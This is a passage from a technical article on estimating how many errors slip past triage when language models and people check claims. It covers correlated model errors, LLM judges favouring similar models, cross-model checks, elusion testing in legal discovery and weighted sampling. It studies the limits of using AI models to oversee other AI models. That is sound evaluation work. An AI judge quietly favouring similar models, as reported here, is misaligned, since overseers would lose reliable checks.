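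Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim. The team can count these 6 contradictions without an answer key, so it knows that false agreement is at least 6%. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim, "larger", and reject the true one, "smaller". The team would see the same answers if "larger" were true. The real rate is 10%, but no further analysis of these verdicts can raise the lower bound above 6%.

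A model with a misconception will usually give consistent wrong answers, accepting the false claim and rejecting its opposite. The bound is therefore weakest for the errors that matter most here. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "Yes", the bound accounted for 30% to 78% of the false agreement between outputs, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 77% of the false agreement between probes. A bound of zero may only mean that the models rarely contradict themselves.

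The opposites also have to be exact, so that one statement must be true and the other false. "The company opened in 1998" and "The company opened in 1999" could both be false, and two models that rejected both would be right. "The company did not open in 1998" works as an opposite, but models sometimes handle negation badly. Within these limits, the bound is an easy way to reject a pair of models. If it is high, the models' agreement isn't safe to rely on.

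### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests show directly how often models make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard, and of 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking wrong options at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random picks.

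Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or were more accurate. The effect of accuracy remained after the researchers controlled for shared company and, on Hugging Face, shared architecture. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from each model's accuracy. More accurate models make fewer errors, but disagreement between them may expose a smaller share of those errors.

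The same similarity can bias model judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

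Two models can share a wrong answer for reasons other than shared training text. One wrong option may be more plausible than the others, which would make even unrelated models agree more often than the random baseline. A faulty answer key can also create apparent shared errors.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited 265,000 sampled answers and mainly studied three OpenAI models: gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's 50 answers to a question agreed in 77% of the results. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Both figures concern gpt-4.1's agreement with itself, not agreement between models. Mini reached that level of agreement less often (62%) and was wrong less often when it did (36%). gpt-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the 48% is not a current error rate.

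Ding then compared gpt-4.1 with three models from another company, Anthropic, on 46 of the questions. The expected figures in the table allow for each model's tendency to favour certain option letters.

| Model compared with gpt-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
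| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess is clear for Haiku and Sonnet, but the result for Opus could be chance. All four models got six of the 46 questions wrong. These numbers are small, and Ding warns that some GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. But the shared wrong answers were often ones that each model gave repeatedly, so neither a consistency score nor a comparison between the models would have flagged them.

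A benchmark of Colombian law gives a similar result. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that average includes questions that only one model failed, it overstates the agreement. A few of the hardest questions were also unfair, for example because they referred to a document the models didn't have.

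### Larger panels

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

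9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6 independent ones.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 22 of the 51, the judges chose different wrong answers, so a rule based on disagreement would have sent those items to a person. On the other 29, they all gave the same wrong answer. These 29 were among 319 items on which the judges were unanimous, and they were right on the remaining 290 (90.9%). Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

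A team also can't work out how often all the models in a large panel fail together by testing them in pairs. For example, three models might each fail two of four questions, with every pair failing exactly one question together. All three might fail the same question and each fail one more alone, or each pair might fail a different question, so that all three never fail the same one. The pairwise figures are identical in both cases. Chen (2026) proves this point in general in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and reports that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations.

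Majority voting can reduce accuracy by hiding useful disagreement. In the Colombian benchmark, the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that consensus can't make the answers more reliable.

Triage can send every question on which the models disagree to a person instead of taking a vote. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so they must have disagreed on the other 205. A person who checked those 205 would leave at most 5 wrong answers among about 100 unchecked ones. This is much safer than the vote but requires checking at least 67% of the questions. Using fewer models would produce fewer disagreements to check but more unanimous errors.

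### When a second model helps

A second model can be useful even if it shares many of the first one's errors, because a model's own confidence can be a very poor guide. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a cheap way to use one. The second model reads the first model's answer, and software records the probability that it gives to each token (a word or part of a word). If the answer has T tokens with probabilities p, then

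cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p)

A two-token answer scores 1.25 if each token has a probability of 0.8. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.02, the score is 10, which marks the answer as risky. In one example, Llama-3-8B generated "1942" as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B assigned "1942" a low probability, so the wrong date received a high risk score regardless of Llama's confidence.

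On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a score based on the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't need to be larger. When Qwen-7B was used to check the similarly sized OLMo-7B, the AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.50, or chance, for OLMo's own uncertainty.

The method failed when the models had similar gaps in their knowledge. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance, although Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.85. The second model's perplexity can also be high on a correct answer that it would have phrased differently. On school mathematics, having the second model solve the problem and comparing the answers worked much better (0.90 against 0.62), though this takes more compute. All these models had at most 8 billion parameters,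 so a team using larger ones would need to repeat the comparison.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model finds errors in longer documents that a repeat review would miss. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the 30 documents, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh sessions found 64 errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

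Coverage did improve, but the reason is uncertain. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The software that matched findings to planted errors may also have treated the two reviewers differently, since some of Claude's reviews were in English and the answer key was in Korean.

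The mixed pair still missed 65 of the 150 planted errors. Claude alone missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. The false agreement formula, applied to missed errors instead of accepted false claims, gives a correlation of about 0.31. Claude found only 21 of the 86 errors that GPT-5.4 missed. If a team accepted everything that neither model flagged, about 43% of the planted errors would remain.

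### Giving the checkers different evidence

Two checkers can also differ in what they read. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills in tables from reports of clinical trials on prostate cancer. One agent receives the whole report, including images of its pages. A second searches the text and sees only the pages it retrieves. Both use the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, so their disagreements can't come from different training. For instance, the first agent may see a value in a figure that is missing from the second agent's text.

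The system sends a table cell to a person if the agents disagree or if a separate check of the cited page fails to confirm the value. These cells made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of its errors. About 27% of these cells were wrong. Correcting them would raise the table's accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, compared with 93.0% for checking the same number of cells at random. These figures also imply that about 7.5% of the unchecked cells were wrong.

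About 59% of the errors remaining after the first round were in cells that both agents had left empty. These cells made up 57% of those still unchecked, so they were only slightly more likely to be wrong than the rest. Two empty cells count as agreement, and most were probably correct because the trial report didn't contain the value. If a reviewer also checked all the empty cells, accuracy would reach 98.0%, but the reviewer would then have checked 63.4% of the table.

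Real reviewers might gain less, because Ahuja and colleagues assumed that reviewers would correct every error they saw, and a language model did the scoring against the clinicians' answers. Empty cells would still be a problem, although a table, unlike ordinary prose, at least shows where a value is missing.

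## Sampling the unchecked part to estimate missed errors

A team can estimate how many errors remain in the unchecked part by checking a random sample of it, a method lawyers call an elusion test. Risk scores and second models do not show this number.

### Five steps

In the report with 1,000 claims, the checkers found 60 false claims among the 200 riskiest and left 800 claims unchecked. The team doesn't know that 40 of the 800 are false, but it can estimate the number as follows:

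1. Freeze the ranking and the cut-off. If the scores change later, claims move in and out of the unchecked part, and the sample no longer represents it.
2. Choose a sample size, here 200, and let a random number generator pick that many of the 800 claims, each with the same chance.
3. Have people check the sampled claims against sources without seeing the risk scores.
4. Divide the errors found by the size of the sample to get the elusion rate, and calculate an interval around it.
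5. Convert the rate and both ends of the interval into missed errors and a capture rate.

Suppose the checkers find 10 false claims in the sample. The estimated elusion rate is 10/200 = 5%, but another sample might have contained 7 errors or 14. The 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of rates compatible with the result, here 2.4% to 9.0%. A sample of 200 would contain 10 or more errors only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 2.4%, and 10 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 9.0%.

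The conversion uses two formulas:

missed errors = elusion rate × number of unchecked claims

capture rate = errors found in the queue / (errors found in the queue + missed errors)

| | Low elusion rate | Estimate | High elusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elusion rate | 2.4% | 5% | 9.0% |
| Missed errors among the 800 | 19 | 40 | 72 |
| Capture rate | 76% | 60% | 45% |

After 200 extra checks, the team knows only that its ranking caught between 45% and 76% of the errors. This interval would be about an eighth shorter if the binomial formula accounted for the sample covering a quarter of the unchecked part. The team can also correct the ten errors it found, which leaves about 30 in the 600 claims that nobody has read.

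A random sample of 200 from the whole report would be less informative. It would contain about 20 false claims, 12 of them in the queue. The estimated capture rate would again be 60%, but the exact interval would run from 36% to 81%. Sampling only the unchecked part avoids checking claims twice.

### Spot checks and verification bias

Many teams check a few low-risk claims, but verification bias can make them misread the results. In Cronin and Vickers's screening programme, few patients with normal scans had biopsies, so a scan that detected 57% of cancers appeared to detect 91%.

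Suppose the checkers of the 1,000-claim report also looked at 40 random claims from the unchecked part and found 2 false ones. Each sampled claim represents 20 unchecked ones, so the 2 errors represent an estimated 40. The queue caught 60 errors, so its estimated capture rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Dividing 60 by the 62 false claims in the log would give 97%, which is too high because it counts the 2 sampled errors without scaling them up.

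The same log makes the score appear to flag true claims more often than it does. Of the 178 true claims in the log, 140 (79%) came from the queue, but the queue held only 140 of the 900 true claims in the whole report (16%).

Scaling up works only if the cases for follow-up were chosen at random. A doctor may order a biopsy despite a normal scan because the patient has worrying symptoms, and such patients probably have cancer more often than others with normal scans. Similarly, a checker who picks 40 odd-looking claims might find 6 false ones, which would scale up to an estimate of 120 false claims, probably too high. A team that gives some claims a higher chance of selection has to allow for this in its calculation.

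### The elusion test in lawsuits

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. The collections are often too large to read, so lawyers use keyword searches or technology-assisted review, which is software that ranks documents by likely relevance. The missed errors in this setting are relevant documents that nobody reads.

Lawyers can badly underestimate how many relevant documents they have missed. Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, recount a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents but had found 20%. Roitblat (2007), in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, explains that the documents used terms the lawyers hadn't thought of. The case concerned a train that failed to stop at the end of the line, which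 the railway's side called "the unfortunate incident" and the victims' side called an "accident" or a "disaster". On one issue, the lawyers had thought of three search terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 more.

Roitblat proposed elusion as a new measure that would be easier to obtain than recall, the share of relevant documents that a review finds. He took the test from factory quality control, where an inspector accepts a batch only if a sample contains no defects. If a share p of the unread documents is relevant, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 98% confident that the share is below p, the lawyer needs a clean sample of

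n = ln 0.02 / ln(1 − p)

This gives 390 documents for a limit of 1% and about 3,900 for a limit of 0.1%.

The unchecked part of the report can contain errors even if a sample of it has none. If 200 of its 800 claims were sampled and none were false, the elusion rate could still be 1.5%, or 12 false claims, because a sample would contain no errors about 5% of the time at that rate (0.985²⁰⁰). Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same 95% limit. This limit is one-sided, so it puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. The two-sided interval used for the ten errors would reach 1.8%, or about 15 false claims.

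Requiring zero errors in the sample is also very strict. In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, Dimm considered a zero-error test that would pass a review with less than 70% recall at most 2.5% of the time. It would fail most reviews with 90% recall, and a review would need more than 94% recall to have an even chance of passing. In the 1,000-claim report, if a ranking left only 4 of the 100 false claims unchecked, a sample of 200 would still include at least one of them about two times in three, and the ranking would fail. An interval estimate of the number of missed errors is more useful than a pass or fail because it distinguishes 4 from 40.

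Courts now treat elusion testing as routine. In the Deal Genius case, the special master, a court-appointed expert, called it "a standard quality assurance practice", according to the law firm Sidley, with samples typically of 1,000 to 2,400 documents. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 documents and found two relevant ones, according to the ruling on FindLaw. That implies about 490 relevant documents in the whole set, with an exact confidence interval of about 60 to 1,800.

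Even professional guidance can get such intervals wrong. EDRM's *Appendix 2*, a sampling guide for lawyers, gives an example in which a sample of 2,488 documents from 995,000 contains 4 relevant ones. It puts the number missed between 1,520 and 1,680 with 95% confidence. That range is the estimate of 1,600 plus or minus 5%, which isn't how sampling error works. The exact interval is about 440 to 4,100.

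### A low elusion rate with poor capture

The main criticism of the elusion test is that a low elusion rate can accompany a poor search. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn against assuming that an elusion rate of 3% means a recall of 97%. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, while recall is the share of relevant documents that the review finds. In their example, a review of a million documents, 100,000 of them relevant, finds 55,000 of the relevant ones and leaves the other 45,000 among 900,000 discarded documents. The elusion rate is 5%, but the review has missed 45% of the relevant documents.

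The recall implied by a sample of the unchecked items depends on how many relevant items have already been found. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, compares two reviews that each leave 100,000 documents unread. Both find 5 relevant documents in a sample of 383, so each has probably missed between 400 and 3,000. Recall would be at least 91% for a review that had already found 30,000 relevant documents, but could be anywhere from 57% to 91% for one that had found 4,000.

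The problem is worst when errors are rare. If only 10 of the report's 1,000 claims were false, even a ranking no better than chance would leave an elusion rate of 1%, with 8 false claims in the unchecked part and a capture rate of 20%. A sample of 200 would contain about 2 of those errors. The exact interval would then range from 1 to 29 missed errors, which corresponds to a capture rate between 6% and 67%. The team could say that few of its unchecked claims were wrong, but it would have almost no evidence that the ranking worked.

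e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012), a lawyer's blog post, contains a real dispute of this kind. A random sample before the search had 2 relevant documents in 1,507, and a sample of the rejected documents afterwards had 1 in 1,065. Roitblat, commenting on the result, estimated that the search had found only 28% of the relevant documents, even though the elusion rate was below 0.1%. But with counts of 2 and 1, the difference between the samples could easily be chance, so the 28% is hardly evidence either. The lawyer replied that the test was meant to find highly relevant documents, and neither sample contained any.

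Missed items differ in importance. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, a law firm's article, notes that an elusion rate doesn't show whether the missed documents are critical. A team should therefore read the errors in its sample as well as count them, since ten wrong drug doses matter more than ten wrong middle initials. The total number of missed items also matters, even when the rate is low. EDRM's *FOMO and eDiscovery* (2019) describes a case in which over 7 million documents went unread and samples put the elusion rate at a "low" 4.8%, which is more than 330,000 relevant documents.

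A team can choose a sample size by working backwards from the capture rate it needs, as the ACEDS article suggests. If the team has found 60 errors and needs a capture rate of at least 50%, it can have missed at most 60 more, or 7.5% of the 800 unchecked claims. If it expects an elusion rate of about 5%, it needs a sample of roughly 430 to bring the upper end of the interval down to 7.5%. That is more than half of the unchecked claims, which is a lot of checking for a single report. The same 430 checks spread over ten similar reports would cover about 5% of the unchecked claims, but the result would be an average for all ten.

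### Sampling every part of the collection

An elusion test also misses false claims that a checker read and passed, because it samples only the unchecked part. The remedy is to sample the checked segments too.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows how much this can matter with an invented review of 5 million documents. An expert rereads a sample from each part:

| Part of the collection | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
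|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

The lawyers would estimate a recall of 250,000 / 330,000 = 76% from the last sample alone, but 225,000 / 605,000 = 37% from all three samples.

The reviewers, not the ranking, caused the difference. The ranking sent them 525,000 of the 605,000 relevant documents (87%), and they rejected more than half of those. Training the reviewers could therefore help this team a lot, while buying a better risk score would do little. An elusion test alone would not have shown that the reviewers were the main source of error.

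A real comparison supports this. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that researchers at the law firm Redgrave tested two kinds of review on 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioids. One used ranking software and a team of 24 people, and the other used generative AI. The elusion sample for the human team contained no relevant documents, so the software reported a recall of 100%. An expert reread a random sample of the whole collection and estimated the team's recall at 64%. The reviewers had wrongly rejected many documents that the software had sent them. The generative AI's recall was 88%.

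Several US judges now require samples from every part of the document collection. In a case about chicken prices, the order required a sample of 500 documents marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 unread, according to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost In re Broiler Chicken*. Judges in cases about Uber and insulin prices rejected plans that relied only on a sample of the unread documents (an elusion sample).

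### Errors that the checkers miss

The people who check the sample make mistakes too. If they catch 80% of the false claims they read, the ten they found imply 12.5 false claims in the sample, and the elusion rate is 5% / 0.8 = 6.25%. The estimated number of missed errors among the 800 claims then rises from 40 to 50.

The same checkers presumably missed errors in the queue too. If the 60 they found there are 80% of the total, the queue contained 75 and they missed 15. The capture rate is still 75 / (75 + 50) = 60%, because the correction applies equally to both parts. But the checkers had removed only 60 of the 125 false claims, or 48%, before taking the sample.

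The capture rate does change if the checkers are less careful with the sample. Suppose they catch 80% of the errors in the queue but only 50% in the sample, because they expect low-risk claims to be true. The ten errors they found in the sample then imply 20 actual errors, so the elusion rate is 10% and triage missed 80 errors. The true capture rate is 75 / 155 = 48%, but the team reports 60%.

Dimm warns of this one-sided effect when people check only discarded documents. Mixing segments from the queue into the sample remedies this. In a lawsuit brought by peanut farmers, the *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia required the lawyers to combine 300 documents marked relevant with up to 2,500 marked irrelevant. The expert who read them could not know which group a document came from or how anyone had marked it before.

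Checkers can also wrongly reject true claims. If they do this to 1% of true claims, some of the ten "errors" are false alarms. The general correction is

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

With a catch rate of 80%, this gives (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 5.1%. A false alarm rate of 1% cancels nearly all of the correction for missed errors, because the sample contains far more true claims than false ones. A second person should therefore check every error found in the sample, which takes little time when there are only ten.

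In legal work, disagreement between checkers can be much larger than the sampling error. Barnett and Godjevac (2011) had seven teams review the same 28,000 documents, and all seven agreed on only 43% of them. In another lawsuit, the two sides could not agree on how many documents in the elusion sample were relevant and resolved the dispute by searching further, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2020).

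*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compares estimates of recall for a commercial tool in a large Irish lawsuit. The original reviewers read an elusion sample, then an independent reviewer read the same sample. The estimates in the last column come from an independent, blind review of samples from all parts of the collection.

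| Topic | Elusion sample, original reviewers | Same sample, independent reviewer | Samples from all parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

On five of the six topics, the original reviewers' elusion test overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. On topic 4, it understated recall by 14 points. O'Halloran and colleagues conclude that lawyers should abandon the test, but two of them created the competing tool that performed best in the comparison. The second column shows that using an independent reviewer alone does not reliably correct the estimate. On topic 7, the independent reviewer found fewer relevant documents in the sample, which moved the estimate further from the one in the last column.

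Checkers of a factual report should disagree less than people judging whether documents are relevant, because whether a claim is true is usually a clearer question. A team can measure its catch rate by having an expert recheck some of the claims its checkers passed.

### Several claims from the same document

The exact interval assumes that each sampled claim provides independent evidence, which holds if the team draws claims one by one from the whole unchecked part. But checkers often save time by choosing a few documents at random and checking several claims in each, because those claims share sources. Errors tend to cluster within a document, for example when one misread table causes errors across a page, so ten claims from one document provide less information than ten from different documents.

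If checkers take m claims from each document and the correlation between errors in the same document is ρ, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the 200 claims come from 20 documents, ten from each, and the correlation between claims in the same document is 0.1, the effective sample size is 200 / 1.9 ≈ 105. The estimate stays at 5%, but the interval widens from 2.4–9.0% to about 1.7–11%. For 800 unchecked claims, that is 14 to 89 missed errors instead of 19 to 72. Taking two claims from each of 100 documents would raise the effective sample size to about 182 with the same number of checks.

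### Repeated looks

A 95% interval is valid for one sample of a size chosen in advance. If the team dislikes the result and draws another sample, a ranking that should fail has another chance of passing by accident. If that chance is 5% per sample, the chance of at least one pass in five samples is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Stopping as soon as an estimate looks good causes the same problem, even with a single sample. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) prove this with a simple case in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. Every document in a large collection is relevant, and the lawyers want to find half of them. They mark ten random documents beforehand and stop when they reach the fifth. Ten random documents divide the collection into eleven gaps of equal average size, so the fifth is on average 5/11 of the way through. The lawyers believe they have found 50% of the documents, but on average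 they have found about 45%.

Some valid tests allow more than one look at the results. Dimm's test starts with 25 random relevant documents and passes the review if it had found at least 24 of them. If it had found 14 or fewer, the review fails. For anything in between, the sample grows to 50 and then, if needed, to 100, 200 and finally 400. The limits at each stage are set so that a review with less than 70% recall passes at most 2.5% of the time overall.

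Cormack and Grossman's method avoids the estimate. Applied to triage, it would have one person check random claims until they had found ten false ones, and keep those ten secret from the other checkers. The others would then work down the ranking until they had found all ten. If they had reached less than 70% of all the errors, the chance that these included all ten would be at most 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Finding the ten takes about 100 random checks if 10% of claims are false, and about 1,000 if 1% are.

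If a team uses the sample to improve its ranking, it also needs to draw a new sample afterwards, because the old 5% no longer represents what remains unchecked.

### Estimating errors from two checkers

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many errors the checkers themselves missed. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

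Suppose two people separately read the same 800 claims in a trial. The first finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, of which 18 are the same. The second checker therefore caught 18 of the first checker's 30, or 60%. If that checker catches 60% of all errors, the 24 they found imply a total of 24 / 0.6 = 40. In general,

estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

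If one checker finds 30 errors and a second finds 24, with 18 found by both, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about 4 remain. The estimated catch rates are 75% for the first checker (18 of the second's 24) and 60% for the second (18 of the first's 30).

Capture-recapture covers only claims that both people read, so it can't replace a random sample of the unchecked part. A team can combine the two by having both people check the sampled claims. The error counts will then be small, which makes the estimate sensitive to the overlap. If the checkers found 8 and 6 errors in a sample of 200, the estimated total would be 9.6 with 5 errors in common but 12 with only 4.

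The calculation assumes that the second checker is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as an error the first one caught. That is usually false, because some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each checker catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, so each finds 50. They share 50 × 0.8² + 50 × 0.2² = 34, and the estimate is 50 × 50 / 34 ≈ 74. The estimate is too low because the easy errors make the overlap large, so the checkers look more thorough than they are.

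This is the correlation that raises false agreement between two models. If c₁ and c₂ are the checkers' catch rates, then

estimated total = true total / (1 + covariance / (c₁c₂))

In the example, the covariance is 0.34 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09, and 100 / (1 + 0.09 / 0.25) is again about 74.

Song's test of AI reviewers shows the effect on a set of 150 planted errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. Capture-recapture would estimate the total at 56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102, about a third too low. If neither checker can find a certain kind of error, such as a plausible reference to a paper that neither looks up, those errors don't affect any of the three counts, so the estimate leaves them out.

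The estimate can also be too high. If one checker concentrates on numbers and the other on names, they will find few of the same errors even if each does the job well. Two people working separately from the same instructions are more likely to produce an estimate that is too low, so a team should usually treat their estimate as a minimum.

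## Estimating the error rate from checks chosen by risk

Most checks in a random sample of the unchecked part go to claims that turn out to be true. A team that prefers to check risky claims more often than safe ones can still estimate the error rate for the whole report if every claim has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

### Counting each error by its chance of selection

A segment's inclusion probability, written q here, is its chance of selection for checking. The estimate divides each error found by its q:

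estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ 1/q

where N is the number of segments and the sum runs over the errors found. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952.

Suppose the checkers of the 1,000-claim report read all of the riskiest 200 claims and each of the other 800 with probability 0.2. They find all 60 false claims among those 200 and, on average, 8 of the 40 among the rest. Each of the 60 counts once and each of the 8 counts five times, which gives 60 + 40 = 100 errors, or 10%. Without the weights, the team would divide 68 errors by 360 checks and get 19%, nearly twice the true rate.

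The weights work because an error with a q of 0.2 adds 5 to the total in a fifth of draws and nothing in the rest, so it adds 1 on average. The same holds for any q above zero. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it equals the true rate on average, even if the risk score is worthless. The elusion test is the special case in which every unchecked claim has the same q.

Pinterest uses this approach to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a daily sample that favours risky and widely seen content, with weights that correct the estimate for this preference. Pinterest had been sampling this way for over a year. A language model labels the samples, and the weights don't correct for its mistakes.

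### Claims with no chance of selection

Ordinary triage has a hard cut-off, which gives the 800 safest claims a q of zero. Their errors are never found, so they can't be weighted, and the estimate is always 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth derive the size of this gap for programs that choose which examples people should label in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021). The estimate falls short by exactly the excluded items' contribution to the average error, which is four percentage points here. Applying the same cut-off to a hundred similar reports would make the 6% more precise but no closer to 10%. Their simplest remedy is to pick the next item at random some of the time and follow the ranking otherwise. Every item then has a chance of selection, but that chance changes after each pick, so the weights have to account for it.

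Error-rate estimates can also be biased when the probability of checking each claim is unknown. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, used a set of chatbot responses that users had all rated for satisfaction. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. As the sample grew, the intervals narrowed but the bias persisted, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. The same problem arises when claims reach a checker through complaints or hunches.

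### Rare checks on the 1,000-claim report

A q above zero removes the bias, but a very small q makes the estimate erratic. Suppose the checkers again read all of the riskiest 200 claims, but read each of the other 800 with probability q = 0.01, which adds about eight checks. The chance that they select none of the 40 confident errors is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

In those two runs out of three, the extra checks find no errors and the estimate is 6%, the same as under a hard cut-off. In the other runs, each confident error found counts as 100 errors and adds ten percentage points to the estimate, making it 16% with one such error (27% of runs) and 26% with two (5%). The estimate averages 10% over all runs, but it is never 10% in any single run and is usually too low.

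The standard deviation of the estimated rate is

√(40 × (1 − q)/q) / 1,000

because each of the 40 errors contributes (1 − q)/q to the variance of the estimated total.

| Chance of checking each of the 800 claims | Extra checks, on average | Chance of finding no confident error | Added by each one found | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 67% | 10 points | 6.3 points |
| 0.05 | 40 | 13% | 2 points | 2.8 points |
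| 0.1 | 80 | 1.5% | 1 point | 1.9 points |
| 0.2 | 160 | 0.01% | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |

If the team wanted only an error rate, ignoring the risk score would be better than using it with a q of 0.01. Checking 208 claims at random from the whole report takes the same effort and gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 2 points instead of 6.3. With 360 checks, the two approaches are about equally precise, at 1.3 points, but checking by risk finds about 68 false claims for the team to correct, compared with 36 for a random sample.

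### The interval after a clean sample

An interval should be wide when an estimate is this erratic, but the usual one shrinks to a single point when the extra checks find no errors. The usual formula estimates the variance by adding (1 − q)/q² for each error found. The 60 errors in the queue add nothing, since their q is 1. If the checkers find no others, the estimated variance is zero and the 95% interval runs from 6% to 6%.

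If they find one, the interval is 16% plus or minus about 20 points, which does contain the true 10%. So the "95%" interval contains the true rate in only about a third of runs, and it is narrowest when it misses. An exact limit for a random sample gives a fairer estimate of the uncertainty. Eight claims without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 31% among the 800, or about 250 false claims, so the rate for the whole report could be anywhere from 6% to 31%.

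In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) constructs a similar failure for a rule that accepts a batch of labels if their weighted error appears to be below 8%. One of 1,000 items carries a tenth of the total weight and is wrong 85% of the time, and the other 999 are always right. The true weighted error is 8.5%, so the rule should reject the batch. But in 15% of samples the heavy item is right, the observed error is zero, and the rule accepts the batch with apparently strong evidence (a p-value of 0.0004). The rule was supposed to wrongly accept a batch at most 10% of the time.

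### Active statistical inference

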